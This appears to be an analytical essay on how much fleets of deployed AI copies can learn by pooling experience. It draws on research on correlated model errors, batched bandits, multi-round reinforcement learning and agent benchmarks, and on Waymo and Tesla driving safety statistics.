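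Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison with random pairs exaggerates the similarity, because two answers to one request always share a topic and a format. In their own tests, 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original experiment scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which leaves some similarity unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but 36 other images appeared, and different prompts made the answers more varied.

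Their result matters for fleets because users already supply different prompts. A company can also tell some copies to try unusual approaches, though customers may object to experiments on their work. Neither group of researchers collected human answers to the same requests, so the experiments don't show how much more varied people's answers would be.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared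 with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. These experiments compared different models, and copies of one model should have even more in common. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 model configurations judged product descriptions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

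### How many independent episodes a fleet has

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a sample. Suppose *n* episodes each give a noisy measurement of the same quantity, such as how often users accept a certain kind of edit. If the measurements are independent and each has variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair has correlation *c*, the variance of the average is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]/*n*. An independent sample with the same variance would have this many episodes:

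**effective number of episodes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)**

At *c* = 0.001, a million episodes count as about 1,000. The first thousand count as 500, and the remaining 999,000 add 499 more. The effective number can't exceed 1/*c*, however large *n* becomes.

| Correlation *c* | Effective number for 1,000 episodes | Effective number for 1 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million |
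| 0.0001 | 909 | 9,901 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |

Researchers often apply the formula to groups of models. *SynthAVE*'s 21 configurations count as about 2.6 independent judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families counted as about two.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to repeated attempts by one model at the same problems. On school-level math, 32 attempts reached 96–98% of the highest possible effective number, 1/*c*. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the 32 attempts were worth about two independent ones. Varying the instructions lowered the correlation by an average of 16% across a wider set of tests, which raises the limit by only about a fifth.

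The correlation between copies in a fleet should be much lower than in these experiments, because the copies work on different problems for different users. The value of 0.001 is invented, and the true value cannot be calculated from a token count.

The formula is also for estimating an average, which is a different problem from training a model to handle many situations, so it only illustrates what a fleet might learn. A thousand ordinary leases may give a very precise estimate of how often users accept the model's edits, but the model can learn something from one lease with an unusual clause that it couldn't learn from the others.

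*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that even for group decisions, the limit on the effective number of voters doesn't always limit the benefit of a larger group. Suppose all voters copy one shared vote on 10% of questions and decide independently on the rest. Any two votes then have a correlation of 0.1, so the group never counts as more than ten independent voters. Yet on the other 90% of questions, each additional voter still makes the majority more reliable.

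A similar split is plausible for a fleet. If every copy misreads the same tax rule, 10,000 records of the mistake provide little more information about it than one. The records may still differ in everything else. One advantage of a shared mistake is that correcting it once in the weights corrects it for every user.

### Why user data has not produced a lasting lead

If each additional record were very valuable, the company with the most users should keep pulling further ahead. Patel points out that this hasn't happened. In December 2025 he saw the three leading companies overtaking one another every month or so, with others not far behind. People had expected user activity and model-written data to work as "flywheels", in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improves it further.

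Redundancy is one possible explanation. At β = 0.5, a company with half as many tasks as the market leader would still encounter 71% as many distinct situations, and one with a tenth as many tasks would encounter 32%. A lead in users would then produce a much smaller lead in experience.

Patel suggests that something else cancels out any advantage, perhaps rumors, reverse engineering or employees who change companies. Competitors who train on a leading model's answers also get some of what it learned from users. Anthropic lists this kind of unauthorized copying, which it calls "illicit distillation", among seven categories of harm in its September 2026 report on misuse, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026).

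Some user data is available to several companies from the start. Arena, formerly LMArena, shares 20% of its data with the companies whose models it tests. The reader who defended long tails offers another explanation, which is that most progress has come from better data and more computing power available to every leading company.

Limits on permission, feedback and retraining may also have kept companies from using enough of their records for a lead to appear. Even the company with the largest fleet could get little benefit from it if it trained on only a small part of its users' sessions.

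The missing lead is therefore weak evidence that user data is redundant. If redundancy is the main reason for it, a company that gained permission to use ten times as many records of the same work would improve only slightly, but if permission and feedback are the main obstacles, the company could gain a clear lead, at least until competitors copied the result.

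## Many copies at once against one learner over time

The formula for pooled experience weights every hour equally, so 1,000 copies working for one day count as much as one copy working for 1,000 days. This would plainly be wrong for people. After one day of violin practice, each of 1,000 beginners can barely hold the bow, but someone who practices for 1,000 days builds on what they learned before and may end up playing concertos.

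Between releases, the copies of a model are in the same position as the beginners. If one copy finds a way around a common obstacle, the others keep running into it until the next retraining round. Adding copies produces more records per round, but not more rounds. This slows learning only if the model has to learn a skill in stages, rather than from many separate attempts.

### Single choices

The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the reward, and tries to lose as little as possible on bad picks. Suppose a hospital has two treatments and a million patients but doesn't know which treatment works better. Its regret is the number of cures it loses compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start.

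In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues asked how much regret increases if the hospital sees results only at the end of each batch of patients. In their method, half of the patients in each batch get each treatment. Once one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the one with the higher average result so far.

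With *T* patients and *B* batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>1/(2 − 2<sup>1−*B*</sup>)</sup>. For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Batches | Exponent | Cures lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| A new decision after every patient | 1/2 | 1,000 |

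Making decisions in four or five batches works nearly as well as making a million decisions one at a time. The number of batches needed grows as log<sub>2</sub>(log *T*), where *T* is the number of patients. That is about four batches for a million patients and five for a trillion.

The early batches have to be small. With three batches, the first should end after roughly 4,000 patients and the second after roughly 95,000. If the hospital used five equal batches instead, 100,000 patients would get the worse treatment before it saw any results.

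In one set of simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients, five batches beat an established method that used about 50, although that method did better in most other tests. Fewer batches can also save a lot of time. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that measures results six months after treatment. The study would take 1.5 years with their batches, but the established method could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

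In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to any number of options. They proved that about log log *T* batches are both necessary and sufficient, and that adjusting the batch sizes along the way gains almost nothing. It takes more batches, on the order of log *T* (about 14 for a million attempts), to keep regret especially low when one option is far better than the rest. Beyond some multiple of that number, updating after every attempt lowers regret by at most a constant factor, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019).

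Cursor's Tab model faces something close to a bandit problem, because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and that choice has little effect on the next suggestion. For skills like this, a company running many copies of a model loses little by retraining only a few times. However, the theory assumes that each option's average reward never changes. That assumption fails when programmers switch to a new software library, and some of the learning has to start again.

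### Long chains of decisions

Suppose a lock has 60 dials that have to be set in order. Each dial has ten positions, and one wrong setting ends the attempt. A learner who remembers every attempt needs at most ten per dial, or 600 in all.

Suppose a fleet of copies instead makes a million attempts before anyone compares the results. The first six dials have a million possible combinations, so if the copies divide these among themselves, one copy gets past the sixth dial. After retraining, every copy has learned the first six settings, and the next million attempts reveal the next six, so the whole lock takes ten rounds.

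| Attempts per round | Dials solved per round | Rounds for 60 dials | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 6 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 9 | 7 | 7 billion |

Going from a million attempts per round to a billion saves only three rounds. Opening the lock in a single round would take 10<sup>60</sup> attempts.

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied problems in which an action's effects depend on *d* numerical features of the situation. They proved that if a task has *L* steps and each deployment provides *N* attempts, the number of deployments needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as *L*/log<sub>*d*</sub>(*NL*). They also found a method that needs only *L* deployments, so this lower limit is nearly exact.

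As with the lock, this is because a learner that handles the early steps badly rarely reaches the later ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, leaving too few to show which option for the second stage is best.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, compared chains directly with bandits. With *A* possible actions at each step and *T* attempts in all, the number of rounds must be at least on the order of

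***L*/log<sub>*A*</sub>(*T*) + log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*T*)**

The chain adds the first term, and the second also applies to bandits. For the lock, with ten settings per dial and 10 million attempts, the first term is 8.6, close to the ten rounds in the table.

These limits hold for any realistic volume, but not for an unlimited one. Huang and colleagues exclude batches that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, because such a batch could cover every possibility at once.

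The copies also have to behave differently from one another. If they all follow one fixed rule during a deployment, the minimum number of deployments grows as *d* × *L* instead of roughly *L*. Copies of one model tend to start out behaving alike, so a fleet may need more rounds than the table suggests. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a second round isn't always enough to make learning practical. In the problems it covers, the number of rounds needed also grows extremely slowly with the number of features.

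### Prior knowledge and other shortcuts

The lower limits assume the hardest problems of each type and a learner that starts without knowing how its actions work. A deployed model already knows a great deal. If it had a 50% chance of setting each dial correctly, a round of a million attempts would be enough to set about 20 dials, and the lock would take three rounds instead of ten. At 90%, about one attempt in 556 would open the lock, so the first round would open it about 1,800 times.

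Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) call this kind of advantage "coverage" in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They measure it roughly by how many answers someone has to draw from the pretrained model to get a good one by chance. That number is 556 at 90% per dial, but about 10<sup>18</sup> at 50%. They show that, in the worst case, poor coverage makes learning take a lot of computation, even for a method that needs little feedback.

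A training method can work with less feedback if it deliberately tries informative answers. Foster and colleagues point out that the most popular methods don't do this and instead rely on good answers happening to appear. Customers also may not want deployed copies to experiment. Foster and colleagues' results come from a simplified model, comparable to training only the last layer of a network.

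Generalization can also shorten the chain. The dials' settings are unrelated to each other, but someone who learns to deal with one difficult supplier can use the same approach with the next. A project with 1,000 steps may contain only a few that the model can't already do. The number of rounds then depends on those few steps, and on whether the model has to solve one before it can reach the next.

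Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments may be enough if attempts begin at points spread throughout the task. Users provide some of this variety, because one programmer may start with an empty folder and another with a nearly finished program. In a simulation, the AI company can save any point and restart from it. Outside a simulation, the only way to practice the fifth year of running a company without the first four is to take over someone else's company.

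### How often models change

Cursor can complete a round in about five hours, but general-purpose models change far less often. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents improve during long tasks, lists in its references OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, published on March 5 and April 23, 2026. That 49-day gap is at the short end of the "every few months" that Jain described in 2025.

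A new release may not incorporate lessons from the previous version's users, because training and testing take time. Most records of people using GPT-5.4, for example, probably arrived too late to be used in training GPT-5.5.

The number of rounds sets a minimum wait that the formula for pooled experience leaves out. If a skill needs *R* rounds and the company releases a model every *D* days, the fleet needs about *R* × *D* days, no matter how quickly it collects records. In the earlier example, a person learns a 1,000-hour skill in 175 days. At 49 days per round, the fleet can complete only three rounds in that time.

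| Time per round | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 hours | 2 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 70 days |
| 49 days | 147 days | 490 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 900 days |

For a skill learned in stages, faster rounds therefore help much more than extra copies. Switching from 49-day to weekly rounds would shorten the ten-round case from 490 days to 70. Doubling the fleet, from one million attempts per round to two million, would not save even one round on the lock.

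The reader who defended pooling in a comment under Patel's December essay expects companies to update their models gradually more often. The comment refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies go from updating their models every few months to monthly and then weekly, before finding a better way for models to keep learning. The reader expects a similar progression, but later. Testing is one obstacle to faster updates. Huang and colleagues started from the observation that collecting data can be quick and cheap while getting a new version approved is slow.

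### Learning within a single run

An agent can learn from its own attempts without being retrained. A copy that kept a list of failed settings could open the 60-dial lock in one session of at most 600 tries. *EdgeBench* tests how well agents learn from their attempts on realistic work.

ByteDance's Seed research team developed the benchmark. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on them. The agent can test its work locally and submit a version to a hidden judge that returns a score or other feedback. Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times per task and analyzed about 38,000 hours of work in all.

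Averaged over the tasks, an agent's best score so far follows a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale:

***S*(*t*) = *S*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (*t*<sub>mid</sub>/*t*)<sup>β</sup>)**

*S*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score the agent would approach, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. In an invented example with a maximum of 60, a halfway time of one hour and a β of 1, the agent scores 40 after two hours, 55 after 12 and 58 after 24.

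The curve fits the averages very closely (*R*² = 0.998). When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the averages for the rest of the 12 hours to within one point on a scale of 100. Progress on single tasks is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by assuming that each solved part of a task helps the agent solve related parts. They expect the curve to fail on tasks with strong bottlenecks, and every step in a chain like the lock is a bottleneck.

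One experiment compared sequential and parallel work on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. Six copies making those attempts in parallel would finish in two hours but score lower on average for the same amount of work.

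A GPT-5.5 agent's attempt to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves shows why continuity helps. The agent submitted 224 versions, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score. It first built a working analysis, then used the judge's feedback to find the weakest part. In one hour, 17 submissions raised that part's score from 64.2 to 89.0. The agent's overall score went from 42.8 to 67.0. A fresh copy would have had to rebuild the analysis before it could find the weakest part.

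Zhu and colleagues also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They measured speed as the points gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models had similar first scores, averaging about 7. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the score, so submitting more often does not fully explain the growth.

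This trend is based on few tasks and less than a year of releases. Newer models may also have already known more about how to improve a weak first answer, even though their first scores were similar. And scores are capped at 100, so a gain of 20 points in two hours can double only twice. The eightfold increase is still large enough to suggest that agents are getting much better at using feedback during a task.

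Learning within a run could replace pooling for some work, especially tasks specific to one office, where no other copy has relevant records. It requires neither retraining nor permission to use other customers' data. But the gains shrink quickly. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. The method also depends on frequent, reliable feedback, which would be hard to get for a contract because few clients would review 224 drafts.

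The agent also has to retain what it learned after the run ends. Working files preserve some of it, but agents that could save files still did better with a larger context window. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. If 1,000 copies receive the same kind of task and share nothing, each has to spend 12 hours learning it.

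The two kinds of learning can work together. One copy could open the lock in 600 tries, and a single retraining round, or just a shared note, could then give every other copy the combination. One round is enough because the first copy did the sequential work within a run. This works when a run is long enough to contain the whole chain of trial and error, as when an agent can rewrite and test a program hundreds of times in a day.

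### Tasks that few copies can attempt

*M*, the number of copies doing a given kind of work, is very small for a task such as winning a war, which a reader might raise as an exception to learning by volume. The table applies the formula with the earlier values: a 1,000-hour skill, a *k* of 1,000 and copies that work around the clock.

| Copies (*M*) | Wait if every hour is usable | Wait if 1% is usable | Highest *k* at which the fleet keeps up, if every hour is usable |
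|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 years | 11,400 years | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.4 years | 1,140 years | 42 |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 417 days | 42,000 |

A single copy's only remaining advantage is that it works 168 hours a week instead of 40, or 4.2 times as long. It can match a person only if it needs no more than 4.2 times as much experience. Ten copies together get 42 times as much experience as a person, which is still too little if they need 100 times as much (*k* = 100).

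The figures for one and ten copies are probably optimistic, because a copy following a war or a merger has to wait for events to happen. If it spends most of the night waiting for news, it gains little experience from those hours. Results can also take years, as in the cancer trials Perchet and colleagues mention, which measure survival after one or three years. If each round takes three years to produce results, five rounds take 15 years, no matter how many patients take part.

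People face the same scarcity, since few generals have commanded in more than a couple of wars. They learn from history, exercises and smaller commands, and a model could use those too. Many copies could practice planning supplies or reading satellite images at the same time, so *M* can be large for parts of a war even if it is 1 for the whole. That practice would not cover the decisions that connect the parts, such as whether to attack before the supplies arrive. Opponents also change tactics in response, so the best choice in one war may be a bad one in the next.

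## Driving fleets as a test of volume

Unlike commanding an army, driving is something thousands of copies of an AI system can practice at once, and they all practice much the same skill. Police crash records also provide a human baseline. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells FSD (Supervised), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over.

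### Miles, lifetimes and lessons

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla's customers had driven 10.1 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by May, 3.8 billion of them on city streets, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). They were adding 28.8 million miles a day, enough to match Waymo's total in under ten days. Tesla also runs some taxis with no supervisor in the car, which had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, eight times as many as three months earlier, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026).

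Waymo assumes that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. That is about 14,000 miles a year for 60 years. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, implies a lifetime figure of nearly 1.1 million miles. The table uses Waymo's figure.

Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. The table uses a higher figure of 50 hours, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles.

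| Fleet | Miles | Driving lifetimes | Multiple of a learner's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 271.3 million | 319 | 181,000 |
| Tesla, supervised | 10.1 billion | 11,900 | 6.7 million |
| Tesla, driverless | 2 million | 2.4 | 1,300 |

Waymo's total includes only miles driven after the software could already drive alone. It leaves out test drives with a person at the wheel and practice in simulation, so Waymo's multiple isn't a measure of *k*.

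Even counting the teenager's 16 years of general experience, Patel puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's supervised miles would take 337 million hours, or 3,600 times as many, which is within his range. Waymo's driverless miles would take only about 100 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake.

Tesla's total is harder to reconcile with the argument from volume. If *k* were a million and every mile were usable, the fleet would match a learner after 1.5 billion miles, or 52 days at the May rate. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, at first indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough for driving without supervision, then raised the figure to 10 billion, according to Electrek. The fleet has passed 10 billion, but customers' cars still require the driver's full attention, according to Carscoops.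 Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla now expects to offer unsupervised driving in those cars around the second quarter of 2027. Either *k* is in the millions, or most of the miles taught the software little, or the software lacks something that more miles can't supply. Tesla also needs its software to drive more safely than a newly licensed teenager, which raises the number of miles required for reasons unrelated to slow learning.

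### What Waymo's miles bought

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. The human rates come from police reports, exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts for the 32% that people don't report to the police. The approximate counts below come from Waymo's published rates and differences. The last column allows for chance in Waymo's count. It uses a 95% Poisson interval and treats the human figure as exact.

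| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes when 404 were expected. It is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 when 169 were expected).

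This is Waymo's analysis of its own cars, but it uses crash reports that the company has to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders can repeat it. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the results don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

More miles haven't clearly made the cars safer. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The reduction in serious injuries rose from 85% (the study's figure, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) to 95%, but with so few crashes the difference could be chance. These figures are cumulative, so they would hide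 a recent improvement, and Waymo was also expanding into new areas.

The extra miles did help Waymo expand to more cities. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, it had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles. Los Angeles had 0.86 after 67 million miles, and Austin had the lowest rate, 0.52, after 21 million. The Atlanta rate reflects only about seven crashes, but together these rates are good evidence for pooling, since cars in a new city evidently benefit from software developed with experience from others.

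Many of the miles were also needed to measure safety. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark. Even a fleet with no serious crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than theirs (e<sup>−0.21 × 14.3</sup> = 0.05). If fatal crashes occur once in 100 million miles, the same test would take 300 million miles, more than Waymo has driven.

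### What supervised miles can show

Tesla's customers had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the US and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver. But the FSD figure measures the software and an attentive driver together, and Tesla treats the driver's ability to take over as part of the system's safety.

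Suppose drivers prevent a share *c* of the major collisions that the software would otherwise have. Alone, it would have one every 5.3 million × (1 − *c*) miles:

| Share of collisions that drivers prevent | Miles per major collision without them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 2.65 million |
| 87.5% | 660,000 |
| 99% | 53,000 |

If drivers prevent more than seven in eight of the collisions the software would otherwise have, the software alone is worse than Tesla's figure for an average driver. That share, *c*, can't be calculated from the collision rate, so billions more supervised miles would make the rate more precise without showing whether the software alone is better or worse than an average driver.

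The measured difference in collisions also depends on the baseline. Tesla estimates the US average from crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed, but counts its own crashes using data from its cars. FSD has 40–69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking, depending on the type of road. That is a 1.7- to 3.2-fold difference, compared with an eightfold difference from the US average. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may choose easier moments to use FSD.

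Federal investigations give a more independent view of the failures. In October 2025, NHTSA opened one covering 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that it had 62 complaints by December. A separate investigation covers fog, sun glare and dust. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA found evidence that FSD can fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver in time, and that it sometimes lost track of the vehicle ahead. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes from partly redacted federal filings. These cases show that serious weaknesses remain after billions of miles, but they don't show how often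 those weaknesses cause crashes.

Tesla's driverless taxis provide cleaner evidence but very little of it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) lists 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles, but these figures don't yet support the title's conclusion. Companies have to report even slight contact, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, so the total isn't comparable with human crashes in police records. The mileage is also too low to compare serious crashes, because an average driver in Austin would have only about 0.3 of them in 2 million miles. More usefully, Motorhead found that in five crashes, some with a safety monitor on board, a remote employee was driving the Tesla taxi, usually because it had stopped or couldn't continue. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor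 Zoox describes this.

Supervised miles have an advantage for training because when a driver takes over, the record contains both the software's mistake and a person's correction, much as it does when a programmer rejects an AI's edit and rewrites it. Driverless miles lack the correction but show what happens when nobody intervenes.

### How a fleet chooses what to learn from

Most driving is uneventful, and there is too much of it to use it all. Tesla's fleet drives 28.8 million miles a day, which takes 960,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. Each car has eight cameras, so the fleet films about 7.7 million hours of video daily.

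A company can program cars to save only the seconds around certain events. Tesla's records include emergency braking, collision warnings, sharp acceleration, hard cornering and warnings to inattentive drivers. Suppose a car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver presses the accelerator. The clip is worth uploading because the driver overrode the car, and engineers can then set other cars to detect similar scenes. Tesla says its training clips include critical situations that most drivers may never encounter, as the earlier calculations about rare events would suggest.

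The triggers can miss important events. If both the software and the driver fail to detect a pedestrian, there may be no braking or correction to trigger an upload. The most serious failures are also rare. The 830 major collisions came from about 5,200 lifetimes of driving.

Simulation can turn one such record into many. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, engineers can combine ten speeds for the child, ten distances to the car and ten lighting conditions to make 1,000 versions. Waymo trains on billions of simulated miles, with artificial images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Tesla also trains in a simulator built from fleet video. But all 1,000 versions contain the same kind of surprise, so new kinds have to come from the fleet.

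### The computer in the car

The author who argued that a teenager's driving lessons follow nearly two decades of other learning also suggests that driving software needs so many miles because it has to fit on a small computer in the car. A small model needs more data than a large one to reach the same level. By the same account, Tesla's current computer, Hardware 4, has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion 4-bit parameters if the software needed no other memory. The brain has about 4,700 synapses for each of those parameters.

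The 16 gigabytes may be the memory of one chip. SemiAnalysis notes that each computer has two chips, and ClubAlfa's *The HW3 ghost* describes a planned upgrade from 16 to 32 gigabytes per chip, or 64 in total. The current total would then be 32 gigabytes. That could hold 64 billion parameters if both chips share one model, but only 32 billion if each runs its own copy as a backup.

Memory speed may be a tighter limit. SemiAnalysis puts it at 224 gigabytes a second for Hardware 4. If the car makes 20 decisions a second and reads every weight each time, its model can't exceed about 11 gigabytes.

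Tesla's older cars support this explanation. The company sold millions with a computer called Hardware 3, which it told buyers was sufficient for full self-driving. According to Electrek (2026), Musk admitted in April 2026 that it isn't, and said it had one-eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis puts the difference at a factor of about 3.3. These cars can benefit from the same records as the rest of the fleet, but by Tesla's own account, more miles of data won't let them drive unsupervised.

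The scaling formula from language models shows how this could happen. Unlimited size would cut a compute-optimal model's data only about sevenfold, but a car's model can be much further from that optimum, because its size is fixed. Suppose the errors from limited size and limited data together have to stay below some limit:

| Share of the allowed error due to small size | Data needed, relative to an unlimited model |
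|---|---|
| 50% | 7 times |
| 90% | 540 times |
| 99% | 290,000 times |
| 100% or more | No amount is enough |

These figures use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for text, and nobody has shown that those constants hold for driving. The figures illustrate why size could matter far more in a car than in a data center.

A car's small computer limits the software it can run, but a company can train and test larger models elsewhere. If size were the main problem, a company could train a model too big for any car and show in a simulator that it learned to drive from a few dozen hours of practice. Nobody has done so, which favors Byrnes's explanation that no existing algorithm can learn from general experience the way a teenager does. The size argument's proponent gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, could match a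 human driver after about two years of varied driving. If those years were continuous, they would be about 350 times as long as 50 hours of lessons.

Size is therefore a good explanation for why more miles can't overcome Hardware 3's limits, but the lack of a general learning algorithm better explains why training needs so many miles. Waymo's record also shows that a car with limited computing power can drive itself, at least with lidar and mapped streets.

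### From roads to offices

Models that do office work don't have to run on a car's onboard computer, so their developers can make them larger when more data stops helping. Their mistakes also usually do less harm. A company can release an agent that gets one spreadsheet in 20 wrong and learn from the corrections, but it could never let a car that crashed on one trip in 20 drive unsupervised.

In most other respects, driving experience is easier to pool than experience from office work. Every car on a road follows the same traffic rules, while two firms may process the same invoice differently. A bad driving decision leads to a collision or a human takeover within seconds, but a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for years. Engineers can simulate how a car brakes on a wet road far more reliably than how a client will react to a proposal. Waymo operates its own taxis, so it doesn't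 need another company's permission to learn from the taxis' driving records. Among office jobs, programming comes closest to these conditions, because code runs in a simulator and tests give results quickly.

Supervised coding agents present the same problem as supervised miles. If programmers review every change an agent makes, a low rate of faults in the finished software is weak evidence of how well the agent would do alone. Suppose a team finds one serious fault per 1,000 approved changes, and its reviewers catch 95% of the agent's serious faults. Without the reviewers, there would be about 20 per 1,000. A company that wants to remove the reviewers has to count the faults they catch, or let the agent work alone where mistakes do little harm.
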